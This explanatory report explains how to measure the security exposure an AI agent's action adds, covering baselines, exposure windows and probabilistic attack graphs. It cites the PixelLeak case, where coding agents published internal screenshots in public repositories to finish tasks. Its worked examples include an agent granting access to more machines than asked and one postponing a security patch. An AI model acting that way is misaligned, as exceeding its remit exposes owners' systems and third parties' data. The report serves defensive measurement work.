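# Measuring how much an AI agent's action changes a system's security exposure

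## What security exposure is and how one action changes it

A system's security exposure is the set of opportunities its current state gives attackers, whether or not anyone uses them. A database that accepts connections from the whole internet is more exposed than the same database behind a firewall, even if nobody attacks either one. Routine administrative work raises and lowers exposure. For example, opening a network path so that two programs can exchange data, or widening a permission so that a colleague can finish a job, makes the system a little easier to attack.

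AI agents, which are language models that operate tools such as a command line or a cloud account on someone's behalf, now do some of this work. An agent can leave a security opening behind even when it finishes its task and damages nothing, so checking only for completion and damage will miss the opening. Determining how large the opening is requires a measure of exposure. Security engineers have several, but they developed them for other purposes, and not all of them measure the same thing.

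### Five days at Snowflake

On 18 June 2026 the data company Snowflake merged a change into the public GitHub repository for its connector for Microsoft's .NET platform. The change reworked a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically in response to an event. This one ran whenever anyone opened an issue (a bug report or request) and passed the issue's title to Jira, the tracker Snowflake's staff use internally.

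The old version of the workflow stored the title in a variable and treated it as data. The new version pasted the title into a shell command, between single quotes. GitHub makes that substitution before the shell reads the command, so the clean-up step meant to neutralize special characters ran too late. A single quote in the title would end the quotation early, and the shell would run whatever came next. An apparent safeguard at the top of the workflow compared the author of a pull request (a proposed code change) with the name of a particular bot, but a newly opened issue has no pull request, so the comparison was true for everyone.

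Five days later, an autonomous bug-hunting tool called Red Agent found the flaw. According to Wiz (2026), the security company that runs it, the tool's first attempt failed on a syntax error, but the corrected one returned a working Jira token within seconds. The token, a string that works like a password, gave read access across Snowflake's engineering, security-compliance and bug-bounty projects. Companies typically use a bug-bounty project to store outsiders' reports of flaws, including flaws they may not have fixed yet.

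Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day and replaced the token on 24 June. Its audit logs showed no unusual queries except Wiz's own, and Wiz said it had deleted what it took, so no harm was found. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) points out that neither the logs nor the token's permissions are public, so the claims about the flaw's reach and the absence of harm depend on the two companies' statements.

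The case became famous because Wiz at first reported that Copilot Autofix, which the merged change lists as a co-author, had written the flaw. Autofix combines a code-analysis engine with a language model to suggest repairs, according to GitHub's *Found means fixed*. But the unsafe lines come from a separate commit of 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer, while Copilot's contribution changed another file. Wiz's chief technology officer conceded this in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*. The companies still disagree about whether Copilot reviewed the unsafe lines and let them through. None of this affects the measurement, because the lines open the same path regardless of who wrote or reviewed them.

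*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, describes a case in which agents clearly created the exposure themselves. Developers had asked coding agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to their proposed changes. GitHub's image upload works in a browser, but the agents worked from a command line, so some created public repositories and put the screenshots there. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. The tasks succeeded in that reviewers could see the screenshots, but the public could see them too.

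### Exposure and the words around it

Security people use "vulnerability", "threat" and "exposure" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. The Snowflake case helps distinguish them because the things they refer to either began at different times or were missing.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Snowflake's vulnerability was the workflow line that pasted a stranger's text into a command. The line was already in the engineer's August 2025 commit, but it could harm nobody for nearly ten months because GitHub was not running that version of the workflow.

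A threat is a person or circumstance that might exploit a weakness. An older NIST definition, which TaoSecurity's *Risk, Threat, and Vulnerability 101* (2005) reproduces, covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks. In June 2026 there was a threat in general. More than three months before the merge, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) had warned open-source developers that attackers were already targeting badly configured workflows. However, the logs suggest that none of those attackers had noticed this particular repository.

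The system was exposed from the merge to the repair. During those days, anyone with a GitHub account could have run commands on the machine that executed the workflow and stolen the token. Exposure requires both a weakness and a way for someone to reach it. If the same faulty line had been in a workflow that only Snowflake's staff could trigger, the vulnerability would have been identical but the exposure far smaller. The amount of exposure does not depend on whether anyone actually attacks.

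Harm is the loss that happens, such as stolen data, altered records or missing money. Snowflake found none, leaving aside staff time and the reading that Wiz did under Snowflake's own disclosure programme. Harm did occur in a more recent case involving customers of the data-platform company Qubole, who had created access roles in their cloud accounts that trusted Qubole's account. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how, between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker used credentials from an account associated with Qubole to enter several customers' systems through those roles, collect secrets and access stored data. The opportunity had existed since the customers set up the roles, and the attack required no further change on their part.

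The remaining term is blast radius, which means how much of a system suffers if an action fails or an attacker takes over one component. At Snowflake it included at least the Jira projects that the token opened. Unblocked's *The Snowflake Copilot Autofix Incident* (2026) points out that the token did not open the platform where Snowflake's customers keep their data, which limits the damage considerably. Blast radius and exposure can change independently. Nothing suggests that the merge altered what the token could open, so the blast radius was probably the same on 19 June as on 17 June. But exposure rose, because anyone with a GitHub account could now cause that damage, whereas very few people could before.

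### The exposure change and its three baselines

Let R be any measure of exposure. It might be a count of reachable machines, a scanner's score or an expected loss in dollars. The exposure change that results from an action is then:

ΔR = R(state after the action) − R(baseline)

If R rises with exposure, a positive result means that the action left the system more exposed than the baseline. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline for the second term, because at least three different states could reasonably serve as one.

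The system's exposure after an action can be compared with three baselines. The most obvious is the state just before the action, which is easy to use because it only takes a snapshot of the settings before and after the agent works. The second is the state the system would be in if the agent had done nothing. This is closer to what people mean when they ask what the agent caused, but it has to be predicted because it can't be observed. The third is the state the system would be in if the agent had finished the same task in the least exposing way. This baseline separates the exposure the task required from the exposure the agent added needlessly.

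The state before the action and the do-nothing state are the same if nothing else is changing the system, but in a real network something else usually is. Suppose a server that holds sales reports has two known flaws, and ten office machines can connect to it. A patch that closes one of the flaws will install automatically at two in the morning. Let R be the number of pairs of one machine and one open flaw that an attacker on that machine could reach. At five in the afternoon, R is 10 × 2 = 20.

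A manager now asks an agent to give two contractors access to the reports, each from a single machine. The agent gives access to all five machines in the contractors' office. It does not touch the patch.

| | Five minutes later | Next morning, after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| R after the agent's action | 15 × 2 = 30 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Change from the state before the action | 30 − 20 = +10 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
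| Change from the agent doing nothing | 30 − 20 = +10 | 15 − 10 = +5 |
| Change from admitting only the two machines | 30 − 24 = +6 | 15 − 12 = +3 |

By morning, the agent's measured effect depends on which of the three baselines is used. Compared with the previous afternoon, the agent appears to have made the server safer, because that comparison includes a patch the agent had nothing to do with. Compared with doing nothing, the agent added five pairs. The third baseline separates the two pairs that the task required (12 − 10) from the three that came from admitting machines nobody had asked for (15 − 12).

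Suppose instead that the agent opens nothing but postpones the patch by a week because the restart would interrupt a long-running job. The snapshots before and after show the same ten machines and the same two flaws, so ΔR against the earlier state is zero both that afternoon and the next morning. Against the do-nothing baseline, ΔR is zero that afternoon and +10 the next morning. A checker that relies only on before-and-after snapshots will therefore miss an agent that cancels an improvement.

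The other two baselines are also ambiguous. "Had the agent done nothing" is vague unless someone specifies what the people around it would have done. Perhaps the manager would have given up, or perhaps a hurried colleague would have opened the server to the whole internet, in which case the agent's five machines would count as a reduction in exposure. "The least exposing way" depends on which ways count. Glow reproduced the screenshot problem in a test with a coding agent, which reasoned that hosting the pictures elsewhere was "the only way" to meet both of its constraints, so it created a public repository. That may be right if the agent is limited to a command line. But it could have stopped and asked the developer to drag two pictures into a browser window, which would have added no exposure. Whoever sets up the measurement has to decide whether that counts as finishing the same task,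 and this decision determines whether the added exposure is classed as unavoidable or entirely avoidable.

At Snowflake, the third baseline is easy to determine from the repair. The company restored the safe handling of the title within a day of hearing about the flaw, which strongly suggests that the workflow never needed the unsafe version and that all of that exposure was avoidable. In general, a figure for exposure change means very little without a baseline.

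### The exposure window

ΔR is a difference between two states, so it doesn't measure how long the added exposure lasts. That duration is the exposure window, and it can vary widely between actions with the same ΔR. For example, an agent opening a port for a ten-minute file transfer and then closing it is less serious than an agent leaving the port open.

It is hard to say how much milder a short exposure is than a long one. Multiplying exposure by hours, so that one hour counts for a tiny fraction of a year, works if attackers arrive rarely and at random, but not if they sweep everything at once. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays a finding by the security company Radware that someone planted hidden commands in at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments across 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The commands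 relied on the same kind of mistake that Snowflake had made. Radware found evidence that they ran in only two cases, but a workflow that was vulnerable only during that hour would have faced about as much risk from the campaign as one that was vulnerable all year.

Fixing a flaw does not always end the window of exposure. Snowflake's repair on 23 June stopped anyone else from taking the token, but Wiz already held a copy, which presumably kept working until Snowflake replaced the token the next day. Replacing the token did nothing about the Jira pages that Wiz had already read, and Snowflake depends on Wiz's assurance that it deleted them. If a malicious attacker had read the pages instead, that part of the window would have no end.

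Some attackers count on this. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes a campaign in which hijacked GitHub accounts pushed a malicious script into repositories. The script ran through the repositories' own workflows and stole their secrets, and the attackers then quickly reverted their changes. Comparing the files before and after would show almost no difference, and an R that depends only on files and settings would give a ΔR of about zero. R can capture the change if the system's state includes who holds copies of which secrets. The reverted repository is then more exposed than the original until its owner replaces every secret the script could have taken.

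Replacing an exposed password or token ends the problem, but other information, such as a billing history, can't be replaced. The images Glow found included one manufacturer's billing screens, which showed a utility company's records.

### An empty port and a copied password

Two awkward cases show how much the definition leaves to the choice of R.

A port is a numbered address at which a program on a machine can accept network connections. If an agent changes a firewall to let internet traffic reach port 8443 on a server, but no program is listening on that port, any attempt to connect will fail. An outside attacker currently gains no new opportunity, so the exposure change is zero under the definition.

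Most engineers would rightly be uneasy with that zero, because exposing a program on that port to the internet took two changes yesterday and takes only one today. If a colleague starts a test program there next month, R jumps from 0 to 1, and the formula attributes the whole increase to the colleague. If the two had acted in the opposite order, it would have attributed the whole increase to the agent. Something similar happened at Snowflake, where an unsafe line added no exposure until it was merged, ten months after it was written.

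The definition still holds in this case, but only because it is explicitly about the present state. To count openings that might matter later, R has to include possible future states. If there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will start a program on the port before the firewall rule is removed, an R that counts expected openings gives 0.2 instead of zero. The result also depends on the attacker. An intruder who already controls the server could start a program on port 8443 and use it as a backdoor, so the empty port is already useful to that intruder.

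Copying a password can increase exposure without changing the number of people who may see it. Suppose eight engineers can read a password in a vault, a program for storing secrets, and an agent copies it into a wiki page that the same eight engineers can read. If R is the number of people who may see the password, then ΔR is 8 − 8 = 0. But an outsider who wants the password now has two places to break into. If the vault and the wiki each have an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that the password gets out is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, which is almost double what it was. The two lists of readers may also diverge. If someone later opens the wiki page to another department, that department can read the password too.

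So the same action can correctly score zero on one reasonable measure and clearly above zero on another, because the measures address different questions. Existing tools can help with four of them. Attack graphs help show what an attacker can reach by mapping how they could combine weaknesses and access step by step. Policy-as-code, which means security rules that run automatically on a proposed configuration, helps identify what the change newly permits. Posture scanners inspect a running system for weak settings and score them. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) helps estimate the owner's expected loss from how often losses occur and how large they are. The empty port adds nothing that an outsider can reach, but it is a new permission. A scanner may well give the system a lower score because of it, and its effect on the expected loss depends on a guess about whether anyone will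 ever start a program there.

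## What an attacker could reach: attack graphs

An attack graph shows how an attacker could use each piece of access to gain the next, which a plain list of flaws does not. For example, a flaw in a database that no outsider can connect to becomes dangerous once attackers can take over a machine that can connect to it. To measure how an agent's action changes exposure, an engineer computes the graph with and without the action and compares the two. This idea is nearly as old as attack graphs themselves. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Phillips and Swiler proposed using the graphs to answer "what-if" questions about configuration changes.

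### From scan results to a conclusion

MulVAL, a widely used research tool, treats the problem as one of logic and turns information about a network into short statements called facts (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005). A scanner on each machine reports which programs have known flaws and which accept connections on which ports. A public vulnerability database describes what each flaw lets an attacker do. Firewall and router settings become facts about which machines may connect to which others, and the administrator enters by hand who has an account on each machine.

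MulVAL then applies general rules about how attacks work. The 2005 version had 24 of them, and none mentions a particular flaw, so newly published flaws rarely require new rules. One of the most important covers attacks on a program over the network. An attacker can run code on machine H, with the rights of user U, if:

- a program on H has a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code;
- that program is running as U and listening on port P; and
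- the attacker can connect to port P on H.

In the NIST report *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Singhal and Ou (2011) apply the rule to a small company network. It has a web server, a database server and a group of employee workstations, each with one known flaw. The web server's flaw is in Apache, the program that serves its pages, and the database server's is in MySQL, the database program. The workstations have a version of Internet Explorer that lets a malicious web page take over the machine. Firewalls restrict connections so that the internet can reach only the web server, the web server can reach the database server, and the workstations can browse both the internet and the company's web server.

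MulVAL can work out that an attacker on the internet could take over the database:

1. The firewall lets the internet connect to the web server's web port, so the attacker can connect to it.
2. Apache is listening on that port, runs as a user called "apache" and has a remotely exploitable flaw. All three conditions of the rule hold, so the attacker can run code on the web server as "apache".
3. By another rule, anyone who can run code on a machine can connect to whatever that machine can connect to. The web server can connect to the database, so now the attacker can too.
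4. MySQL is listening there with full administrator rights, and it has a remotely exploitable flaw. The original rule applies again, this time to the database server, and the attacker gains full control of it.

The attack graph shows these derivations, with one node for each fact, each attack step and each privilege the attacker gains. As Homer, Ou and McQueen explain in *From Attack Graphs to Automated Configuration Management*, an attack step needs all of its conditions, while a privilege needs only one of the steps that lead to it. Removing one condition therefore disables a step, but the attacker may still gain the same privilege through another step.

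Some attack steps don't exploit a software flaw. In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, the workstations run programs stored on a shared file server, so an attacker who takes over the server can replace those programs and wait for an employee to start one. An agent that gives too many people write access to a folder of shared programs would add an attack step even if no program on the network had a flaw.

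### The agent's firewall rule

Suppose a manager wants staff to be able to query the database from their desks, so an agent adds a firewall rule that lets the workstations connect to it. Singhal and Ou's network already includes this connection, and they consider removing it as a possible fix. Their graph therefore shows the network after the agent's action, and deleting the connection gives the graph from before the action.

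The action adds one fact, that workstations may connect to the database port. This allows one new attack step, in which an attacker who can run code on a workstation connects to the database. The graph grows from 28 nodes to 30 and is otherwise the same.

Those two nodes are enough to double the number of paths to the database, if paths that return to a machine the attacker already holds don't count. Before the action there were two:

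- web server → database
- malicious web page → workstation → web server → database

The action adds two more:

- malicious web page → workstation → database
- web server → workstation → database

The new path that starts with a malicious page matters more, because it avoids the web server. An attacker who can't break into Apache can now reach the database by tricking one careless employee. In the other new path, the attacker takes over the web server and plants something there for an employee's browser to load. This path adds little, because an attacker who controls the web server can already connect to the database directly.

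### Monotonicity

The derivation above assumes monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses access they have gained, and that gaining more never makes a later attack harder. Once the derivation establishes that the attacker controls the web server, no later step removes that conclusion.

Monotonicity greatly reduces the computation required. If a network offers n privileges, each of which the attacker either has or lacks, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. A method that treats each combination as a separate state of the network may have to examine them all, which for 30 privileges means more than a billion states. Under monotonicity, the order in which the attacker gains privileges doesn't matter, so the program can keep a single list of everything the attacker could get and add to it until no rule produces anything new. With 30 privileges, the list can grow at most 30 times. The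 work therefore grows polynomially with the size of the network (for instance, with its square) instead of exponentially.

Modern hardware has not eliminated the difference. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, generated a state-by-state graph for a network of 150 computers, a fifth of which had a flaw. The graph had 5.9 million states and took up 13.5 gigabytes. Twenty years earlier, Ou and colleagues had analysed 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds on a desktop PC. The two networks were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives a rough idea of how much computation the assumption saves.

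The monotonicity assumption fails when an attack destroys something the attacker needs. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who exploits a flaw in a name server and crashes it, and so can't use it to reach other machines. The assumption also fails if a noisy attack leads staff to lock the account the attacker was using.

Ignoring such losses can add attack paths that wouldn't work in practice, but it can't hide ones that would, provided that each step depends only on things the attacker has. This is a sensible way to err when judging a single network, but it's less safe when comparing two. If the graph before an action contains a path that would fail in practice because its first step crashes a machine needed for the second, the target already counts as reachable, so a working path that the action opens looks redundant.

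SPEAR drops the assumption. It uses an AI planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, to find attacks and then to find changes that would block or lengthen them. Podder and colleagues prove that without the assumption, deciding whether any attack path exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

When the network changes, SPEAR also lets the administrator update an earlier copy of the model, instead of building a new one, and run the analysis again. On a test network of six servers, the shortest attack from a chosen set of starting points took three steps, and replacing an old version of Apache raised that to five. However, SPEAR's own search considers only changes that remove something, such as a flaw or a connection, because its purpose is to strengthen networks. To measure the effect of an agent adding a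 connection, someone would have to add it to the model and compare the results. SPEAR can also be slow. On simulated networks of 10 to 30 machines, the average time to find two alternative fixes ranged from about a minute and a half to more than two hours, though a single before-and-after check should be quicker.

### TVA, NetSPA and MulVAL

The three best-known research tools all assume monotonicity and differ mainly in their inputs and output. TVA (Topological Vulnerability Analysis) chains together attacks from a library that lists each attack's conditions and effects. Ou and colleagues object that people have to build this library by hand. Their own tool, MulVAL, takes the effects of flaws from a public database and derives every privilege an attacker could gain. NetSPA, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, computes which machines can connect to which through the firewalls, then lists every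 machine an attacker could take over from a given starting point and the level of control they would have.

NetSPA comes closest to what this report needs. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, list judging a proposed firewall change among its uses. They explicitly assume the worst case, that an attacker who can reach a flaw will exploit it. The results therefore show which attacks are possible, but not how difficult they are.

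All three tools can handle large networks. According to Singhal and Ou, MulVAL's computation grows roughly with the square of the number of machines, as does TVA's in the worst case. TVA can reduce this by grouping machines that connect freely to one another, which has let it process tens of thousands of machines within a minute. The growth is closer to linear for NetSPA. Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) ran NetSPA on more than 50,000 simulated machines in under four minutes. On a working network of over 250 machines, it helped them discover a previously unknown configuration error.

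Collecting the data takes longer than analyzing it. In Ou and colleagues' tests, scanning one machine took 236 seconds, while analyzing the data for 200 machines took 0.22 seconds. Changing only a firewall rule doesn't require a new scan, so the check could run before the agent acts without a noticeable delay.

### Comparing the graphs before and after

The exposure change ΔR still depends on which feature of the graph we use as R. The table shows several candidates applied to the agent's firewall rule, with all the workstations treated as one machine. Here, an exploit is one use of a flaw to take over a machine.

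| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machines an outsider can take over | 3 | 3 |
| Paths from the internet to the database | 2 | 4 |
| Fewest exploits an outsider needs to take the database | 2 | 2 |
| Paths that need only that many exploits | 1 | 2 |
| Fewest exploits needed by someone already on a workstation | 2 | 1 |
| Fewest other machines to patch to cut the database off | 1 | 2 |

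The number of newly reachable machines is the easiest result to explain to a manager. Here it is zero, because the database was already reachable before the action and an extra path doesn't change that. But the action gave attackers a new opportunity, so this measure misses part of what exposure is supposed to cover.

Counting all the paths does register the change, but the count is unreliable. It includes the pointless detour from the web server through a workstation, and it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) ran MulVAL on eight test networks with 199 machines in total and got 495,360 paths. Adding one path to a count that large doesn't show how serious the new path is, which could be anywhere from trivial to disastrous.

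The length of the shortest path depends on where the attacker starts. For an outsider it stays at two exploits, but for a dishonest employee at a workstation it falls from two to one. Phillips and Swiler recommend looking at the whole set of shortest and nearly shortest paths, partly because any estimate of an attacker's effort is uncertain. This works well here because the number of two-exploit paths from the internet rises from one to two, and the set excludes the detours.

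Another approach is to measure how much the two graphs differ in structure. A standard distance is one minus the ratio of the size of the largest part they share to the size of the larger graph. Measured in nodes, the distance for the agent's rule is 1 − 28/30, or about 0.07. Removing the rule would also score 0.07, so the figure doesn't show whether exposure rose or fell, and it would be smaller if the same rule were added to a larger network. A differential attack graph is more informative because it shows which parts appeared or disappeared. One version arranges the changes in a matrix so that an analyst can see how much changed and what caused it. Here it would show the new connection between the workstations and the database. This helps an analyst find the cause, but the amount of change in a graph still doesn't measure how dangerous the change is.

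For an asset that attackers could already reach, the last row of the table is the best guide. Suppose the company can't take the database offline to patch it. Before the agent's action, patching the web server would have cut attackers off from the database. Afterwards, the company has to patch the workstations as well. The new path also raises Singhal and Ou's estimate of the chance that an attacker takes over the database from 0.12 to 0.47.

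The assumed attacker also affects whether the database counts as "already reachable". Phillips and Swiler's method takes an attacker profile as one of its inputs. If the attacker can exploit browsers and MySQL but not Apache, the database becomes reachable only after the agent's action, so the number of newly reachable machines is one instead of zero.

### Changes that interact

Attack steps need several conditions at once, so two changes that are each harmless alone can together create an attack path. Suppose the company has patched the web server and the database, but not the workstations. One agent lets the workstations connect to the database. Another restores an old, flawed version of MySQL because an application needs it. With only the first change, the attacker can reach the database but finds no known flaw there, and with only the second, the attacker can't reach the flaw. With both,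 the attacker needs two exploits, one to compromise a workstation through a malicious web page and one to compromise the database from that workstation.

If R is the number of machines an outsider can take over, the agent that acts second gets all the blame, as with the empty port. Averaging over the two possible orders would give each agent half the blame, but then each agent's result would depend on what the other did.

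A better measure for this case is the number of flaws unknown to the defender that an attacker would need to reach the database. At the start it is two, one in the web server and one in the database. The new connection reduces it to one, because the attacker no longer needs the web server. Restoring the old MySQL also reduces it by one, because the database's flaw is then known. Each action lowers the count by one regardless of the order, so the first agent gets a warning before the path is complete.

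MulVAL can compute this by adding invented flaws to its facts and running the rules again. Ou and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of program. Trying each invented flaw alone took 12 seconds, and trying every pair took 273 seconds. The method crudely assumes that all programs are equally likely to have an unknown flaw. It also can't detect a new path to something that known flaws already expose, because the number of unknown flaws an attacker needs is zero both before and after.

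A new account can also make old flaws exploitable. Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on a real network with 700 users, where the workstations had four known flaws. Only the one in an image-handling library let an outsider in, so the administrators patched it. Only someone who could already run programs on the workstations could exploit the other three. The administrators trusted everyone with that access, so they left those flaws unpatched, which avoided a restart. If an agent later gave an untrusted contractor an account on those workstations, the contractor could exploit all three flaws, even though the agent had not changed the software.

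Changes can also interact when one of them gives an attacker a redundant path. In the original network, where every machine has its flaw, the company might patch the web server a week after the agent opens the database to the workstations. Snapshots would show that the agent's action made no new machine reachable and that the patch did not protect the database. But without the agent's rule, the patch would have made the database unreachable. Measured after the patch against the do-nothing baseline, the agent's action therefore added one reachable machine.

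Homer and colleagues describe a similar trap on a network modelled on a real power company's. After defenders block access from the internet to the web server, and from the remote-access server to the internal network, an attacker can still go from the remote-access server to the web server and from there into the internal network. The step between the two servers looks pointless in the original graph because the attacker has a more direct way in. Homer and colleagues therefore hide such steps from people trying to understand the graph but keep them for choosing countermeasures.

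### What the graph leaves out

An attack graph includes only the flaws, machines and connections that someone has entered or a scanner has found. Snowflake's workflow flaw, for example, was in the company's own code, so a scanner that looks for publicly listed flaws would not have found it.

Scanners also miss publicly known flaws. Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL a commercial scanner's results for 199 machines and had two teams of Swedish government security specialists attack the machines for two days. The attackers took full control of 34 of the 119 machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to fully control. In all 34 cases they used a flaw that the scanner had not reported. When the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still got only seven of the 34 right, because it assumed that a remote attack gives the attacker an ordinary user's rights rather than an administrator's.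 The attackers used only public tools and known exploits, so undiscovered flaws did not cause these errors. The test networks were, however, unusually out of date.

Such errors sometimes cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, since both graphs contain them, but an omission can also hide the whole effect of an action. If the scanner misses the MySQL flaw in the example network, MulVAL will classify the database as safe both before and after the action, and the number of reachable machines will not change however widely the agent opens the firewall.

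An incomplete inventory causes the same problem, and agents can make the inventory incomplete. If an agent starts a temporary server and nobody adds it to the list of machines to scan, the server won't appear in the graph. The tool would then report no change, even though attackers could use the new server.

Attack graphs can miss exposure that doesn't involve taking over a machine. The 2005 version of MulVAL could handle 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the collection Ou and colleagues used, but it had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data. The screenshots Glow found in public repositories are even further outside its rules, because anyone could open them without attacking anything. A graph of exploits and network connections would therefore look the same before and after an agent published them.

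## How likely an attacker is to get there: probabilities on attack graphs

The attack graphs described so far show an easy attack and a nearly hopeless one in the same way. A probabilistic attack graph gives each attack step a step probability, the chance that the step succeeds once its preconditions hold. A program can use these to calculate each machine's compromise probability, the chance that an attacker gains control of it. If R is a database's compromise probability, the exposure change from an agent's firewall rule is a single number between −1 and 1. This number can reflect a new path even to a machine that attackers could already reach.

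### Combining the steps

Most of these calculations use two rules. When an attacker has to complete several steps in a row, their probabilities multiply, so a step with probability 0.2 followed by one with probability 0.6 gives 0.12. When any of several paths would be enough, the attacker fails only if every path fails, so the probability of success is one minus the product of the paths' failure probabilities. Two paths with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

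Longer paths therefore lower the result, and extra paths raise it. Wang, Singhal and Jajodia argue in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs* that any sensible measure should behave this way. Even a path harder than the existing ones gives attackers another chance.

The rule for alternative paths works only if the paths are independent, and they often share a step. Suppose an attacker must first steal a password for a company's remote-access gateway, and succeeds with probability 0.1. Ten servers sit behind the gateway, and each leads to the target with probability 0.9. Each path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the rule gives 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.61. The true figure can't exceed 0.1, because nine attackers in ten never get past the gateway. The correct calculation combines the ten servers first, then multiplies by the gateway's probability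 once, which gives almost exactly 0.1.

The mistake also distorts estimates of how much exposure changes. If an agent adds the tenth server, the careless calculation gives an increase of about 0.04, but the real increase is negligible.

### The database with and without the agent's rule

The small company network of Singhal and Ou has five uncertain steps:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The attacker takes over the web server through its Apache flaw | 0.2 |
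| The attacker takes over the database through its MySQL flaw | 0.6 |
| An employee visits a malicious website | 0.8 |
| An employee visits the company's own website after an attacker has compromised it | 0.5 |
| A malicious page takes over the workstation that opens it | 0.9 |

Before the agent's action, only the web server can connect to the database. The attacker has to take over the web server and then the database, so the database's compromise probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Starting from a workstation doesn't help, because the attacker still has to get through the web server and can already try that from the internet. In the model, the Apache exploit either works for this attacker or doesn't, wherever the attempt comes from.

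The agent's rule lets the workstations connect to the database too. An attacker can now get into a position to attack the database in two ways that don't overlap:

1. The attacker takes over the web server. The probability is 0.2.
2. The attacker fails at the web server but takes over a workstation through a malicious website. The probability is 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.576.

Together these give a probability of 0.776. The attacker then needs the MySQL exploit to work, so the probability of compromise is 0.776 × 0.6 = 0.4656, or about 0.47. The agent's action raises this probability by 0.35, making the database almost four times as likely to be compromised.

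The 0.5 probability that an employee visits the compromised company site doesn't affect this calculation, because it matters only when the attacker already controls the web server and can therefore connect to the database anyway. It does affect the workstation's probability. The chance that an employee opens some malicious page is 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82, and multiplying by 0.9 gives a 0.738 probability that the workstation is compromised.

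Treating the takeovers of the web server and the workstation as independent gives (1 − 0.8 × 0.262) × 0.6 = 0.474, slightly above the correct 0.466, because it double-counts attackers who reach the workstation through the web server. Also giving each route its own attempt at the MySQL flaw raises the answer to 0.51. Whether a second attempt should count depends on why the first one failed. Trying again from another machine might work if the exploit fails at random, but not if the attacker has no working exploit.

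One figure in Singhal and Ou's published results is probably a slip, because it doesn't fit their model. They list the workstations at 0.74 both in the original network and after the company patches the web server. The patch removes the attack through the company's website, so the second figure should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Their figure for the database in the same scenario, 0.43, agrees with this, since 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.432, whereas 0.74 would have given 0.44.

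An action's effect also depends on the rest of the network. If the web server is patched and the agent's rule is absent, an outsider has no known way to reach the database, so the probability that the database is compromised is zero. Adding the rule raises it to 0.43. In the original network, which is less well defended, the same rule raises the probability by only 0.35.

### Loops

The example network contains a loop. An attacker on the web server can plant a malicious page for employees, take over a workstation and connect back to the web server. Each machine's probability of compromise therefore depends on the other's, so a program that calculates them one at a time can't start with either.

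Wang, Islam and colleagues show in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* that the remedy depends on how attackers can enter the loop. If every step requires another step in the loop to succeed first, nobody can enter, and all the steps get a probability of zero. If attackers can enter at only one point, the program can delete the step that leads back to that point. The example network is harder because attackers can enter at the web server from the internet or at a workstation through a malicious site, and deleting either connection would discard a real attack.

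Their solution is to count each attacker only the first time they reach a machine. To calculate the workstation's probability, the program deletes every step that leads out of the workstation. That leaves the web server with its 0.2 from the internet, and the workstation's probability is 0.738, as before. To calculate the web server's probability, the program goes back to the full graph and deletes the steps that lead out of the web server. Counting only first arrivals makes sense under the monotonicity assumption, because an attacker gains nothing by returning to a machine they already control.

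Wang and colleagues interpret a step probability as the fraction of attackers who can and will carry out that step, and a compromise probability as the fraction of all attackers on the network who get that far. On this reading, 0.47 means that 47% of the attackers who try will take over the database. The figure doesn't depend on how often attackers try, so a bank under constant attack and a bakery that nobody has noticed could both get 0.47. Converting it to a chance per year requires an estimate of that frequency.

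### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of states of the nodes that influence it. Singhal and Ou credit Frigault and colleagues with the idea of converting attack graphs into Bayesian networks. In the example, the database's table would list its chance of compromise as 0.6 if the attacker controls the web server, a workstation or both, and zero otherwise.

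The calculation then weights each combination by its probability. After the agent's action, the attacker controls both the web server and a workstation with probability 0.162, only the web server with probability 0.038, only a workstation with probability 0.576, and neither with probability 0.224. The first three add up to the 0.776 found earlier. Shared steps are not counted twice because each combination appears only once.

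Staff can also update a Bayesian attack graph with evidence. If they discover that an attacker has taken over a workstation, the database's compromise probability is 0.6 with the agent's rule and would be 0.13 without it. The 0.13 is slightly higher than before because the attacker may have come through the web server. The rule therefore adds 0.47 instead of 0.35, so an agent that knew about the intrusion would have a stronger reason not to open the connection. Evidence also changes the probabilities of earlier steps in an attack. If the staff find that someone has taken over the database, the chance that a workstation is also compromised rises from 0.74 to 0.95, while the web server's rises only from 0.20 to 0.26, so they should check the workstations first.

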